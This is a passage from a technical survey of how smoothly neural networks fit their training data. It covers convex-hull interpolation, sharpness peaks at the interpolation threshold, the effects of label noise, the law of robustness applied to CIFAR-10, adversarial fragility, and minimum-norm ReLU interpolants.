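A sufficiently smooth function provably gives nearly the same output on almost all random images, because in high dimensions almost all of them lie close to the set where the function is near its median value. For CIFAR-sized images with pixel values between 0 and 1, if the slope of a class probability never exceeds 0.09, more than 99 per cent of random images get a probability within 0.1 of the median. If the slope can reach 1, the result guarantees nothing. The steepest slope of a large network is unknown in practice, so the result makes the uniform maps plausible but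 doesn't fully explain them.

A large region where the network predicts one class need not be flat, either. On MNIST, Novak and colleagues found steeper slopes along the random ellipses than near the training digits. Far enough out in any direction, a ReLU network's units stop switching on and off, and its output changes linearly from there. The small two-input network from the previous section outputs −3 at (1, −2) and −30 at (10, −20), so its confidence in the negative class keeps growing with distance from the data.

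### Do new images lie between the old ones?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new images almost never lie between the training examples, so a trained network is rarely filling in gaps between them. By their definition, a new input lies between the training inputs if it is inside their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of those inputs. They call this interpolation too, but stress that it is unrelated to reaching zero training loss.

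For inputs that are single numbers, the convex hull of the training inputs is the interval from the smallest to the largest, and most new inputs fall inside it. This becomes rare with more dimensions, because an input is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training input in even one direction. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread uniformly in a ball with a large number of dimensions d, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

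Many researchers assume that photographs lie on or near a data manifold, a set with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Balestriero and colleagues point out that a manifold can bend through many dimensions. When they tested a one-dimensional curve that does this, new points on the curve still mostly fell outside the convex hull of the training points. The chance that a new point falls inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve, not on the dimension of the curve itself.

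They then looked at feature space, where an image's coordinates are the activities of a network's hidden units. They picked a random subset of the 512 features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and, using only those features, measured what share of test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

| Data set | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
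| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding features can move an image out of the hull but never into it, so the shares of images inside the hull can't be higher with all 512 features than with 30. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) also reports that test images lie well outside the hull, both in pixel space and in learned features. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) finds the same in the 64 features of a ResNet's last hidden layer.

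Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts these facts but argues that the hull was measured in the wrong coordinates. The points between the two ends of an arc all lie off the straight line that joins those ends. To find coordinates that follow the curve, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, on the 128 features of several small image classifiers. Four to eight numbers per image were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. In these compressed coordinates, almost all test images lay inside the hull.

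This reply is only partly convincing. With so few coordinates, most points fall inside the hull anyway, as the 10-feature column of the table shows. Compression can also move points from outside a hull to inside it. Balestriero and colleagues had already shown this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others until standard methods reduce the cube to two dimensions. Still, four to eight numbers are enough to preserve the accuracy, which shows that these classifiers use far fewer dimensions than their features have.

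Bonnasse-Gahot's other result avoids the dispute over coordinates. With 16 compressed coordinates, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, which allowed a comparison between images inside and outside it. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the classifier was right much better than hull membership did. Images far from any training image were misclassified more often even inside the hull, while images just outside it but close to a training image were usually classified correctly. The pattern held for most of the networks and distance measures tested, except for some of the weaker classifiers on CIFAR-10.

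A point can lie "between" training images in at least three senses. In pixel space, weighted averages of training images lie between them, but these averages look like double exposures, and test images almost never fall among them. Khromov and Singh's mixtures and the triangles inside Somepalli and colleagues' planes therefore give limited evidence about test performance. Moving along the data manifold, for example by shifting a digit sideways, keeps the image realistic, but experimenters can test only the kinds of change they think to try. Feature space is closer to what the classifier uses, but the network has shaped that space, so an image may be close to a training image there because the network already treats the two alike. In pixel space, smoothness matters whether or not a test image lies inside the convex hull of the training images, because the output can change by at most the distance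 moved times the steepest slope along the way.

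## Do larger and longer-trained networks fit their data more smoothly?

Networks become sharper as they grow wider, until they are wide enough to fit every training example. Beyond that width, they become smoother. Longer training, by contrast, keeps making the function steeper, even while the loss around the training images flattens. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers of small images, often with labels that the experimenters deliberately changed.

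### Sharpness peaks at the interpolation threshold

In 2022 Gamba and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 64 sizes on CIFAR-10 after giving 20 per cent of the training images wrong labels. The networks all had four convolutional layers and differed only in base width, the number of filters in the first layer, which ranged from 1 to 64. Each later layer had twice as many filters as the one before, so the number of weights grew roughly with the square of the base width, from 510 to about 1.56 million. Every network trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. None used weight decay (a penalty on large weights), data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or batch normalisation, so any smoothness had to come from the architecture and the training procedure.

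Training error first reached zero at width 15, where the network had about 87,000 weights for about 50,000 images. The rule of thumb of multiplying examples by classes would have put the threshold at about half a million weights. Test error and the sharpness of the loss both peaked near width 15 and fell in wider networks. The slope and curvature of the loss dropped rapidly beyond that width, both at the training images and when averaged along paths leading away from each one. The pattern held around both correctly labelled and mislabelled images, with higher peaks around the mislabelled ones.

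The narrowest networks were smooth too, but like the flat line in the five-point example, they fitted almost none of the wrong labels. Only the networks well past the threshold were smooth and fitted all the labels.

The peak doesn't require artificial label noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images in each, test error and sharpness both peaked at the threshold when networks were trained on the original labels. Gamba and colleagues also trained ResNet18s in a way closer to ordinary practice, with data augmentation and Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. The threshold moved to width 18 and test error peaked slightly before it, but sharpness again rose and fell. The main text describes these ResNets as having batch normalisation, but the appendix describes them as lacking it, so it's unclear whether the result covers networks with batch normalisation.

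### Wide regions around wrong labels

In the widest networks that Gamba and colleagues trained, the loss was nearly flat around mislabelled images, and the networks kept predicting the wrong label some distance away from those images. This differs from a common picture of double descent, in which a polynomial of very high degree can fit noisy points by spiking at each wrong value and staying close to the truth elsewhere, much like the spike in the five-point example. If large networks spiked in the same way, it would be easy to see how they fit wrong labels and still predict well.

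The predictions are better evidence of a smooth fit than the flat loss, which could come from confidence alone. The share of points on each path where the network predicts the training label rose steadily with width, and in the largest networks it was also high around mislabelled images. This agrees with Somepalli and colleagues' finding that, in wide ResNets, fitted mislabelled images sit in the middle of their own regions.

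However, these regions are wide only in a limited sense, because the paths lead only to slightly degraded copies of the same photograph. A new photograph of a frog is usually much further away. If a training photograph of a frog were mislabelled, the network could give the wrong label to all these copies without changing its predictions for any other frog.

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) used the feature space of the last hidden layer to find each mislabelled image's nearest neighbours among the correctly labelled images. Whether most of those neighbours belonged to the mislabelled image's true class depended on the architecture.

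| Network and data | Share of mislabelled images whose neighbours are mostly of their true class |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4,000 MNIST digits | About 70% before the threshold, nearly 100% in wide networks |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Falls before the threshold, returns to about 60% in wide networks |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Falls to 0% at the threshold and stays there |

In the wide fully connected networks, a mislabelled 4 sits among correctly labelled 4s, so a new 4 that resembles it will probably still be classified correctly. In the ResNets, the mislabelled image sits with the class of its wrong label, as expected if wrong labels occupy wide regions. The convolutional networks were built much like those in the 2022 experiment, and for them the two findings can both be true if the region around a wrong label covers altered copies of the image but not most of its neighbours. With added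 label noise, Gu and colleagues' wide convolutional networks beat the wide ResNets by about 5 per cent in test accuracy. Isolating wrong labels may explain this, but the two architectures differ in many other ways.

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, argue that the fully connected networks in this comparison were too small to separate mislabelled images from the rest. They trained three larger ones on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent wrong labels, two of them for a million epochs. For each true class, they compared the network's average internal activity on correctly labelled and mislabelled images. In the two larger networks, these averages moved far apart during training, especially in the layers nearest the output. Correctly classified test images produced activity similar to that of correctly labelled training images, while misclassified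 test images resembled the mislabelled ones.

This could mean that wrong labels capture some of the test images. But part of the resemblance is expected, because the network assigns the images in both groups to a class other than their true one, and the layers near the output largely reflect the assigned class. Kubo and colleagues measured internal activity, not slopes, so they don't establish how far the region around a wrong label extends.

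### Two tests that separate smoothness from accuracy

In the main experiment, smoothness and test accuracy improved together beyond the threshold. Gamba and colleagues suggest that this happens because most labels are correct. A network near the threshold does not fit all the correctly labelled images smoothly. A much wider network fits every image smoothly, which improves accuracy near correctly labelled images and reduces it near wrongly labelled ones. If this explanation is right, then when most labels are wrong, smoothness should still increase with width but accuracy should not.

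The first test used CIFAR-100. Gamba and colleagues picked 20 of the 100 classes at random, changed 80 per cent of the training labels in those classes, and left the other classes unchanged. This makes 16 per cent of all the training labels wrong, although the paper gives the figure as 20 per cent. They could then separate the test images in corrupted classes from those in unchanged classes.

As the networks got wider, the loss became smoother around both correctly and wrongly labelled training points. Test error on the untouched classes peaked and then fell a second time, as usual, but this second descent disappeared on the corrupted classes. Greater smoothness therefore came with better test performance only where the training labels were mostly right.

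In the second test, every training label in CIFAR-10 was wrong. Sharpness still peaked near the threshold and fell as the ResNets grew wider, while their accuracy on test images stayed close to random guessing. Finding the true pattern therefore can't explain why wide networks become smooth, because these labels contained almost nothing useful to learn.

Both tests show that smoothness is not enough for accuracy. They are weaker evidence that wide regions around wrong labels cause the errors that remain at ordinary noise levels. With 80 per cent of a class mislabelled, nearly any method that treats its labels as correct would do badly on that class, whether the regions around the wrong labels were wide or narrow.

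### The function becomes smoother with width too

A wide network's loss might look smooth only because the network is confident, so in 2023 Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman measured the slopes of the logits, which confidence does not flatten. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet18s and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, again without explicit regularisation. In all of them, the typical slope at the training images rose with network size up to the interpolation threshold and then fell. For the convolutional networks and ResNets, the slope followed the same pattern at test images and at random noise, and the product of the layer norms also peaked near the threshold.

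Khromov and Singh found the same rise and fall in the steepest slope at any training image. The table gives their values for one set of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with its original labels.

| Width | Weights | Steepest slope at a training image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

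The steepest slope fell to one-seventh of its value as the width increased from 10 to 40. The network of width 5 was about as smooth as the one of width 25, but it was too small to fit its data.

Logit slopes depend on the scale of the outputs, so a wide network could in principle lower them just by producing smaller scores. Khromov and Singh's experiments with squared error make this explanation unlikely. Squared error is lowest when the correct class scores 1 and the others score 0, so every network that fits its data well has outputs on about the same scale. In their fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, the slopes still peaked near the threshold and then fell.

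These results are about width, but networks can also grow by adding layers. Khromov and Singh trained five networks on MNIST1D, with one to five hidden layers of 64 units each. From two layers upwards, the steepest slope increased roughly with the square of the number of layers, even though all five networks had more weights than training examples. The steepest slope also rose about fourfold as the training set grew from 100 to 4,000 examples. A larger modern network may also be deeper and have more data to fit, so we can't assume that it is smoother than its predecessor.

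Width may help because the weights of wide networks barely have to move during training. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman measured how far each layer's weights moved, relative to their starting size. In nearly every layer, this distance peaked at the interpolation threshold. Wide networks fitted the data in fewer epochs and ended closer to their initial weights, at which a network computes an almost constant function. Khromov and Singh saw the same peak in the total distance the weights travelled. They also found that, in networks of the same size, Adam moved the weights further than plain gradient descent did and produced a much steeper function. This comparison shows that size alone doesn't determine smoothness, though none of these results proves that distance controls it.

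### From clean labels to random ones

Khromov and Singh also varied width and label noise together. They trained convolutional networks of 15 widths, from 5 to 40, on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 100 per cent of the labels shuffled, in steps of 10. They stopped training when the gradient of the loss was almost zero or after 20,000 epochs, and recorded each network's steepest slope at any training image.

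At every noise level, the steepest slope rose and then fell as the networks became wider. The peak moved towards wider networks as noise increased, as expected if the peak marks the interpolation threshold, because fitting more wrong labels takes more capacity. The widest networks fitted even completely random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did, which agrees with the test in which every label was wrong.

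At a fixed width, the function's steepest slope first increased with the proportion of wrong labels, then decreased. To explain this, Khromov and Singh propose a memorisation threshold, the proportion of wrong labels above which a network of a given size can no longer fit them.

They illustrate the idea with inputs on a line, where the label is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for the rest. If a few labels are wrong, a network can fit each one by adding a steep rise or drop. If all the labels are random and the network is too small to fit them, its best fit is 0 everywhere, which is as smooth as a function can be. A larger network can fit more wrong labels before this happens.

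The memorisation and interpolation thresholds appear to be the same limit, since a network can run out of capacity either because it is made smaller or because its labels are made noisier. Khromov and Singh plot the slopes alongside test loss rather than training error, however, so their grid doesn't directly confirm that slopes start to fall exactly where fitting fails. It does show why smoothness is ambiguous on noisy data. A network can be smooth because it fails to fit the wrong labels or because it has enough capacity to fit them without steep slopes, and the two cases can be told apart only by its training error.

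### Why the function steepens while the loss flattens

The results on training time seem to conflict. Khromov and Singh trained two networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST1D. During training, the steepest slope at a training point grew 63-fold in the network with 256 hidden units and 40-fold in the one with 65,536, while the upper bounds on the slope grew 66-fold and 10-fold. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet also became steeper. But in the 2022 experiment, in networks past the interpolation threshold, the slope of the loss rose and then fell over the 4,000 epochs, roughly in step with test error.

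The growth factors are so large partly because training starts from a nearly flat function. In the network with 256 hidden units, the steepest slope rose from about 0.37 before training to about 24 at the end. Almost any function that separates ten classes will be much steeper than one that gives nearly the same output everywhere. The usual classification loss rewards ever larger scores, but that doesn't fully explain the growth, because slopes also grew under squared error.

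The rest of the conflict disappears once we recall that confidence flattens the loss but not the function. Suppose there are two classes, and training multiplies the whole function by a growing number a without changing its shape. At some training point, let the score in favour of the training label and the slope of the function both equal a. The slope of the standard logistic loss at that point is then

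a / (1 + eᵃ)

| Slope of the function (a) | Probability given to the training label | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.048 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.033 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

The function becomes a hundred times as steep. Meanwhile, the slope of the loss rises almost sixfold and then drops to about a hundredth of its starting value. The decision boundary doesn't move, so no prediction changes.

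The measurements fit this account, although real training also changes the shape of the function. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman found that the slopes of the logits rose throughout training, at every width, in convolutional networks and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent wrong labels. These networks were much like the ones whose loss had flattened in the 2022 experiment. Khromov and Singh found that converting a trained network's logits into probabilities greatly reduced its steepest slope.

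Wrong labels probably make the temporary rise in the loss slope larger. Early in training, a network tends to predict a mislabelled image's true class with growing confidence, so its loss on the wrong label is high and steep. The loss flattens there only after the network has fitted the wrong label.

Width affects how long the function keeps steepening. In Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman's experiments, narrow networks soon stopped changing and left much of the noise unfitted. Networks near the threshold needed a very long time to fit the last examples, and their slopes kept increasing throughout. Wide networks fitted everything quickly and then steepened only slowly. Test error over epochs followed the rate at which the slope grew, not the slope itself. Humayun and colleagues observed that the number of kinks near training points falls late in training. This is compatible with Gamba, Azizpour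 and Björkman's results, because a function can have fewer kinks and steeper pieces at the same time.

Theory allows this growth but does not require it. Khromov and Singh derive an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant that rises in proportion to the number of training steps if the learning rate (the size of each step) is constant and the gradients are bounded. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (2025) proves that eventually decaying the learning rate limits the constant. In its small experiments, networks trained at a constant rate ended up with slopes similar to those of networks trained with decay, so decay may matter more for the proof than in practice.

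### Larger data sets and ordinary training

The experiments that vary width use images of at most 32 by 32 pixels or shorter signals. Khromov and Singh's ImageNet runs follow networks of fixed size during training, so they provide no evidence about the effect of width. Even on small data, the effect is less clear at extreme widths, because on MNIST1D the upper bound on the slope began to rise again in fully connected networks with up to 131,072 hidden units.

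Outside image classification, Gamba and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes on two translation tasks, one of which used 200,000 English–French sentence pairs. The slope of the loss at the training points again peaked along with test error. But they measured the slope only for the loss, and they switched off the regularisation that such models normally use, apart from a slight softening of the targets.

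Ordinary regularisation can shrink or remove the peak. When Khromov and Singh capped the norm of every layer, the slopes and the test loss rose and fell less with width. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports a similar effect on test error in models with random, untrained ReLU features and 20 per cent label noise. With 512 training examples and no penalty on the weights, the error above the best achievable was 0.034 for 64 features, 0.33 for 528 (at the threshold) and 0.099 for 4,096, which is still about three times the smallest model's. A small penalty on the weights removed the peak.

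Recent results on training time also depend on the set-up. Kubo and colleagues trained three networks, and only the largest showed a second descent. Its test loss started to fall after about 7,000 epochs, while the medium network's never rose and the smallest network's rose without recovering. The larger networks also had more layers, so width alone may not explain the difference. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) attributes its second descent over epochs to the non-standard training recipe, and reports that the descent vanished when the labels were clean. Someone training with mostly correct labels and ordinary regularisation may therefore never see the peak in test error, though the function can still become steeper for as long as training continues.

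## How many parameters does a smooth fit require?

Networks near the interpolation threshold fit noisy labels with steep functions, while much wider networks can fit them more smoothly. The universal law of robustness, which Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021, helps explain this. Fitting n noisy examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant takes about nd parameters, where d is the number of input coordinates. A model between these two sizes can fit the data only with a function that is steep somewhere.

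The theorem grew out of a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, proposed that if such a network has k hidden units and fits n typical examples exactly, its Lipschitz constant is at least about √(n/k). A smooth fit would then need about one hidden unit per example, whereas one unit for every d examples is enough to fit the data at all. Each unit has about d weights, so a smooth fit would need about nd weights in total, compared with about n for any fit.

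### The law and its assumptions

Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, states the law for labels between −1 and 1. If a model with p parameters has a mean squared training error at least ε below the noise level, then with high probability

Lipschitz constant ≥ ε √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithms. The noise level is the error that even the best possible predictor makes on new data. If the true labels are 1 and −1 and a share q of them flips at random, the noise level is 4q(1 − q), or 0.36 when 10 per cent flip. An exact fit has no training error, so for an exact fit ε equals the noise level.

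The law requires noisy labels because a small model can fit some noiseless data smoothly. If every label were 0, a constant function would fit them. The law also assumes that the weights are bounded and that the outputs don't change too abruptly when the weights change.

The remaining assumption, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs. As with the random images described earlier, a function that changes slowly must take nearly the same value at almost all inputs. Formally, if f has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most

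2 exp(−dt² / 2cL²)

where c is a constant that depends on how the inputs are distributed. With d = 3,072 and c = L = 1, fewer than one input in a million gives an output more than 0.1 from the average. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 satisfy isoperimetry, as do Gaussian inputs scaled to a typical length of 1.

### Why noise is hard to fit smoothly

The proof starts with one function of Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the labels. To get below the noise level, its outputs must follow the noise, rising where the noise raised a label and falling where the noise lowered one. By isoperimetry, the outputs are a constant plus fluctuations of about L/√d. The constant doesn't help, because the noise averages out to about zero. The fluctuations can follow the noise only by luck, and the probability that they do so closely enough over n examples is at most about

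exp(−ε²nd / L²)

up to a constant in the exponent.

A single function will therefore almost certainly fail, but a model with p parameters can produce many functions. Since the weights are bounded, we can lay a fine grid over their possible values, so that every function the model can produce is close to one on the grid. With 1,000 values per weight, the grid contains 1,000^p functions, or about exp(6.9p). The probability that any of them succeeds is at most the number of functions times the probability that a single one succeeds. Success is very unlikely unless 6.9p is at least about ε²nd/L², and solving for L gives the law. A finer grid changes the result only by a logarithmic factor.

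The same argument gives the figure of n for an ordinary fit. If there is no limit on how steep a function can be, its outputs can fluctuate by about 1 instead of L/√d. This removes the factor d from the exponent and makes a fit possible with about n parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls to about √(n/p) when the inputs are bounded but otherwise arbitrary, so the factor d depends on isoperimetry.

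A network can fit any n distinct examples with only about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, using a construction cited in *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025). When the labels are noisy, such a network must violate the counting argument's assumption that outputs change only moderately with the weights, because the argument would otherwise rule it out.

### The numbers for CIFAR-10

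For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The table gives √(nd/p) for models of several sizes, leaving out ε, constants and logarithms. The last column sets d to 30, an arbitrary figure for the number of dimensions in which photographs really vary.

| Parameters | √(nd/p) with d = 3,072 | √(nd/p) with d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 1.65 million | 9.6 | 0.95 |
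| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Halving the bound takes four times as many parameters. A model with 10 million parameters has a bound of 3.9, but the theorem does not guarantee that a real network will have this slope.

The bound assumes images rescaled to a length of about 1. A mid-grey image with pixel values of 0.5 has a length of about 28, so with unscaled pixels the bound of 3.9 becomes 0.14. The bound also shrinks as label noise decreases. If we turn the task into a yes-or-no question, the bound falls from 3.9 to 1.4 with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, and to 0.16 with 1 per cent flipped.

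The constants in Peter's version of the theorem matter even more, dividing the bound by at least another 512 and bringing it below 0.01. The slope must be at least 1 anyway, because two images of length 1 are at most 2 apart and their labels can differ by 2. So for CIFAR-10, the law is a useful guide to how the required size grows with n and d, but it doesn't prove that any particular network is steep.

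### Pixel count or intrinsic dimension?

A smooth fit to ImageNet's 1.2 million images needs about 180 billion parameters if d is the pixel count, but about 36 million if d is 30. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues argue that if the data lie on a manifold that satisfies isoperimetry, the relevant d is the manifold's dimension.

The pixel count is almost certainly too high a dimension to use for photographs. Average brightness changes slowly as the pixels change, yet it differs greatly between a night scene and a snowfield. Isoperimetry with d = 3,072 and a small constant c would make such differences extremely rare. Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry in a smaller dimension either, and von Berg and colleagues leave this question open. In their test on synthetic Gaussian data, width helped less when the inputs were less concentrated around their average.

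Peter examines what happens when extreme values are more common than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds if p, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For CIFAR-10, that limits p to about 3 million, and the logarithm lowers the limit further. Well beyond the limit, the bound falls faster as the model grows, and a smooth fit provably requires only about n√d parameters instead of about nd, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. Peter also constructs inputs for which this weaker bound is correct up to a constant factor, but only for models vastly larger than their training sets.

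### Other losses and unbounded weights

The original theorem uses squared error. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024) extends it to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

The assumption of bounded weights is harder to drop. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law of robustness, which left open whether networks with a single hidden layer could do the same. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that the law holds for single-hidden-layer ReLU networks even with unbounded weights, up to one logarithmic factor, when the inputs are Gaussian or uniformly distributed on a sphere.

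The proof uses the function's kinks, which occur where hidden units switch on or off. At almost every such point, only one unit switches, so the change in slope there must come from that unit alone. If the slope never exceeds L, no kink can change it by more than 2L, however large the original weights are. This lets Shmalo lay a grid over functions instead of weights. The bound depends on the number of distinct kink surfaces, so adding hidden units that duplicate existing kinks doesn't lower it.

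### Size permits smoothness without producing it

The law is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it rules out smooth fits by small models but doesn't show that large models fit smoothly. Shmalo constructs a large ReLU network that does. It fits n examples with 2n hidden units, and its Lipschitz constant stays bounded as n grows, provided the inputs are far enough apart in a high-dimensional space.

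*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) derives a lower bound on steepness that shrinks exponentially as a network gains layers. Yet the deeper networks that Khromov and Singh trained were steeper. The findings are compatible because a trained network can be much steeper than the bound requires.

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, prove that whether a larger model can fit the data more smoothly can depend on the type of model. They measure sensitivity as the slope at a typical test input multiplied by the input's length, so that rescaling the data doesn't change the result. Their first model has random, fixed hidden units, and training adjusts only the output weights. For many common activation functions (the functions that hidden units apply, such as ReLU), this model's sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth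 root of the number of training examples, however large the model is. The proof requires high-dimensional inputs.

Their second model approximates a wide network whose weights barely move during training. If the activation function is even (it gives the same value for z and −z), the model's sensitivity is at most about √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, once the model has at least about as many hidden units as there are examples. In this case, the size that the law requires is also enough.

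Experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10 agreed with the theory. On the synthetic data, with the activation z², sensitivity kept falling as the models grew. With tanh, an S-shaped activation, it levelled off at a much higher value. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments used only two classes from each data set. Neither model changes its hidden units during training as much as an ordinary network does.

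### Average and worst-case smoothness

A network can be smooth for most small changes to an input and steep for a few. If the output's gradient has length g at an image with d input values, a random change of length δ shifts the output by about δg/√d, but the worst change of the same length shifts it by about δg. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, the worst change has about 55 times the effect. Random noise may therefore leave a prediction alone while a deliberate change of the same size, which produces what is called an adversarial example, reverses it. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that deep networks are extremely vulnerable to adversarial examples, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, still describe the vulnerability as unsolved.

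The Lipschitz constant is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can change a classifier's answer, because it depends on the scale of the scores and is the worst case over all inputs as well as all directions. Von Berg and colleagues instead use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which still assumes the worst direction. They prove a similar law for this distance. If even the best available classifier makes errors, a classifier that fits n examples with about n parameters must have a small average distance, and a large average distance requires about nd parameters.

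They also trained fully connected networks with up to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, to at least 99 per cent training accuracy. They attacked each input with increasingly large changes until the prediction changed. The average size of the change needed rose with width and then levelled off. An attack can miss a smaller change that would also alter the prediction, so the true sizes may be smaller. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly.

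The number of parameters needed depends on how large a change to its input the network must withstand. Kim and colleagues require the prediction to stay constant within some radius of every training example. They express this radius as a fraction of half the smallest distance between examples with different labels. If the fraction is small enough, robustness requires almost no extra parameters, but for a data set of CIFAR-10's size their proof covers only fractions below about one in 14 million. At a fraction of one half, some data sets of that size require at least 768 units in the first hidden layer, or about 2.4 million weights in that layer.

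Robustness at the training points doesn't guarantee robustness on new data either. More and colleagues show that if a function fits its training labels exactly and has Lipschitz constant L, moving each input by a distance ρ can raise its mean squared training error to at most L²ρ², which is 0.01 when L = 1 and ρ = 0.1. But if 10 per cent of labels flip at random, the error on equally noisy new data is at least 0.36, even if the inputs aren't moved.

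### Why a large trained network can stay fragile

Two functions can fit the same data equally well but differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them. Imagine 25 clusters of inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each labelled 1 or −1, whose centres have length 100 and lie at right angles to one another. One function adds up the input's components along the directions of the centres, each multiplied by its cluster's label. Scaled to give the correct label at every centre, this function has a slope of 0.05 everywhere, so a move of 20 units from any centre can change the sign of the output.

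The other function uses one ReLU unit per cluster, which turns on only when the input is more than halfway towards that cluster's centre. An input at a centre must move a distance of about 71, half the distance to the next centre, before the sign changes. The slope near the centres is only 0.02. Although this function is harder to fool than the first, its Lipschitz constant is twice as large, at 0.1, because all 25 units can be on at once far from the data.

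Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that training can lead to the fragile kind of solution. Their proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on well-separated clusters of inputs by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the network approaches one that classifies new inputs well, but a shift in the input much smaller than the distance between clusters can change its answer. This happens at any width, even though a robust network exists. The harmful shift depends on the clusters rather than on the particular input or trained network, so an attacker can reuse it.

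*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already proved a similar result for robustness at the training points. In its experiments, one small change reversed the predictions for almost every example, even when there were many more examples than input coordinates. Both proofs rely on gradient flow's tendency to fit the data with small weights. In these settings, that tendency makes the network fragile even when it has enough parameters for a robust fit.

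## What curve does a network with small weights draw between points?

Networks often end training with small weights, partly because many people train them with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Gradient descent can also favour small weights without a penalty, as in the proofs about fragile networks just described. Some functions need larger weights than others, so favouring small weights also favours the functions that can be built from them. Researchers call the exact fit that needs the smallest weights the minimum-norm interpolant. With one input and one hidden ReLU layer, it joins the training points with straight lines or, on some stretches, with a line that bends only one way.

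### The price of a kink

A hidden unit adds a · relu(wx + b) to the output. The graph of this term has one kink, at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by a|w|. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) measures the size of a network's weights as half the sum of their squares, leaving out biases such as b. For this unit, that is ½(a² + w²).

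Doubling w and b while halving a changes the cost but not the function, so we can look for the cheapest scaling. Because (|a| − |w|)² is never negative,

½(a² + w²) ≥ |a||w|

with equality when |a| = |w|. The cheapest version of the unit therefore costs |a||w|, which is exactly the size of its slope change. Adding up the units gives the total change of slope, ∫|f″(x)| dx. For a function made of straight pieces, this integral is the sum of the sizes of the slope changes at the kinks. A curved function can have a finite cost too, because a network can approximate it with more and smaller kinks without raising the total.

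The formula that Savarese and colleagues prove also has a boundary term:

cost = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes at the far left and far right. The line y = x shows why the term is necessary. It has no kinks, but the network still needs two units to draw it, relu(x) − relu(−x), and each costs 1. The formula correctly gives 1 + 1 = 2. Many later papers add a straight-line term that carries no penalty, which removes the boundary term.

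### Small weights choose the tent

In the five-point example, where only the label at 2 is wrong, the tent's slope changes by 1, −2 and 1, which total 4 in absolute value. The slope of the spike of half-width 0.05 changes by 20, −40 and 20, which total 80. The boundary term is zero for both functions because they are level at the far left and right.

The slope of any exact fit must average 0, 1, −1 and 0 over the four intervals between the points. The slope must therefore change by at least 1, 2 and 1, for a total of at least 4. Small weights therefore select the tent, which is the less accurate of the two curves because of the wrong label.

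Weight decay of ordinary strength doesn't produce an exact fit, because missing a label slightly can reduce the total change in slope. Savarese and colleagues prove that even then, at least one of the best solutions is made of straight pieces with kinks only at training inputs.

### The rule between neighbouring points

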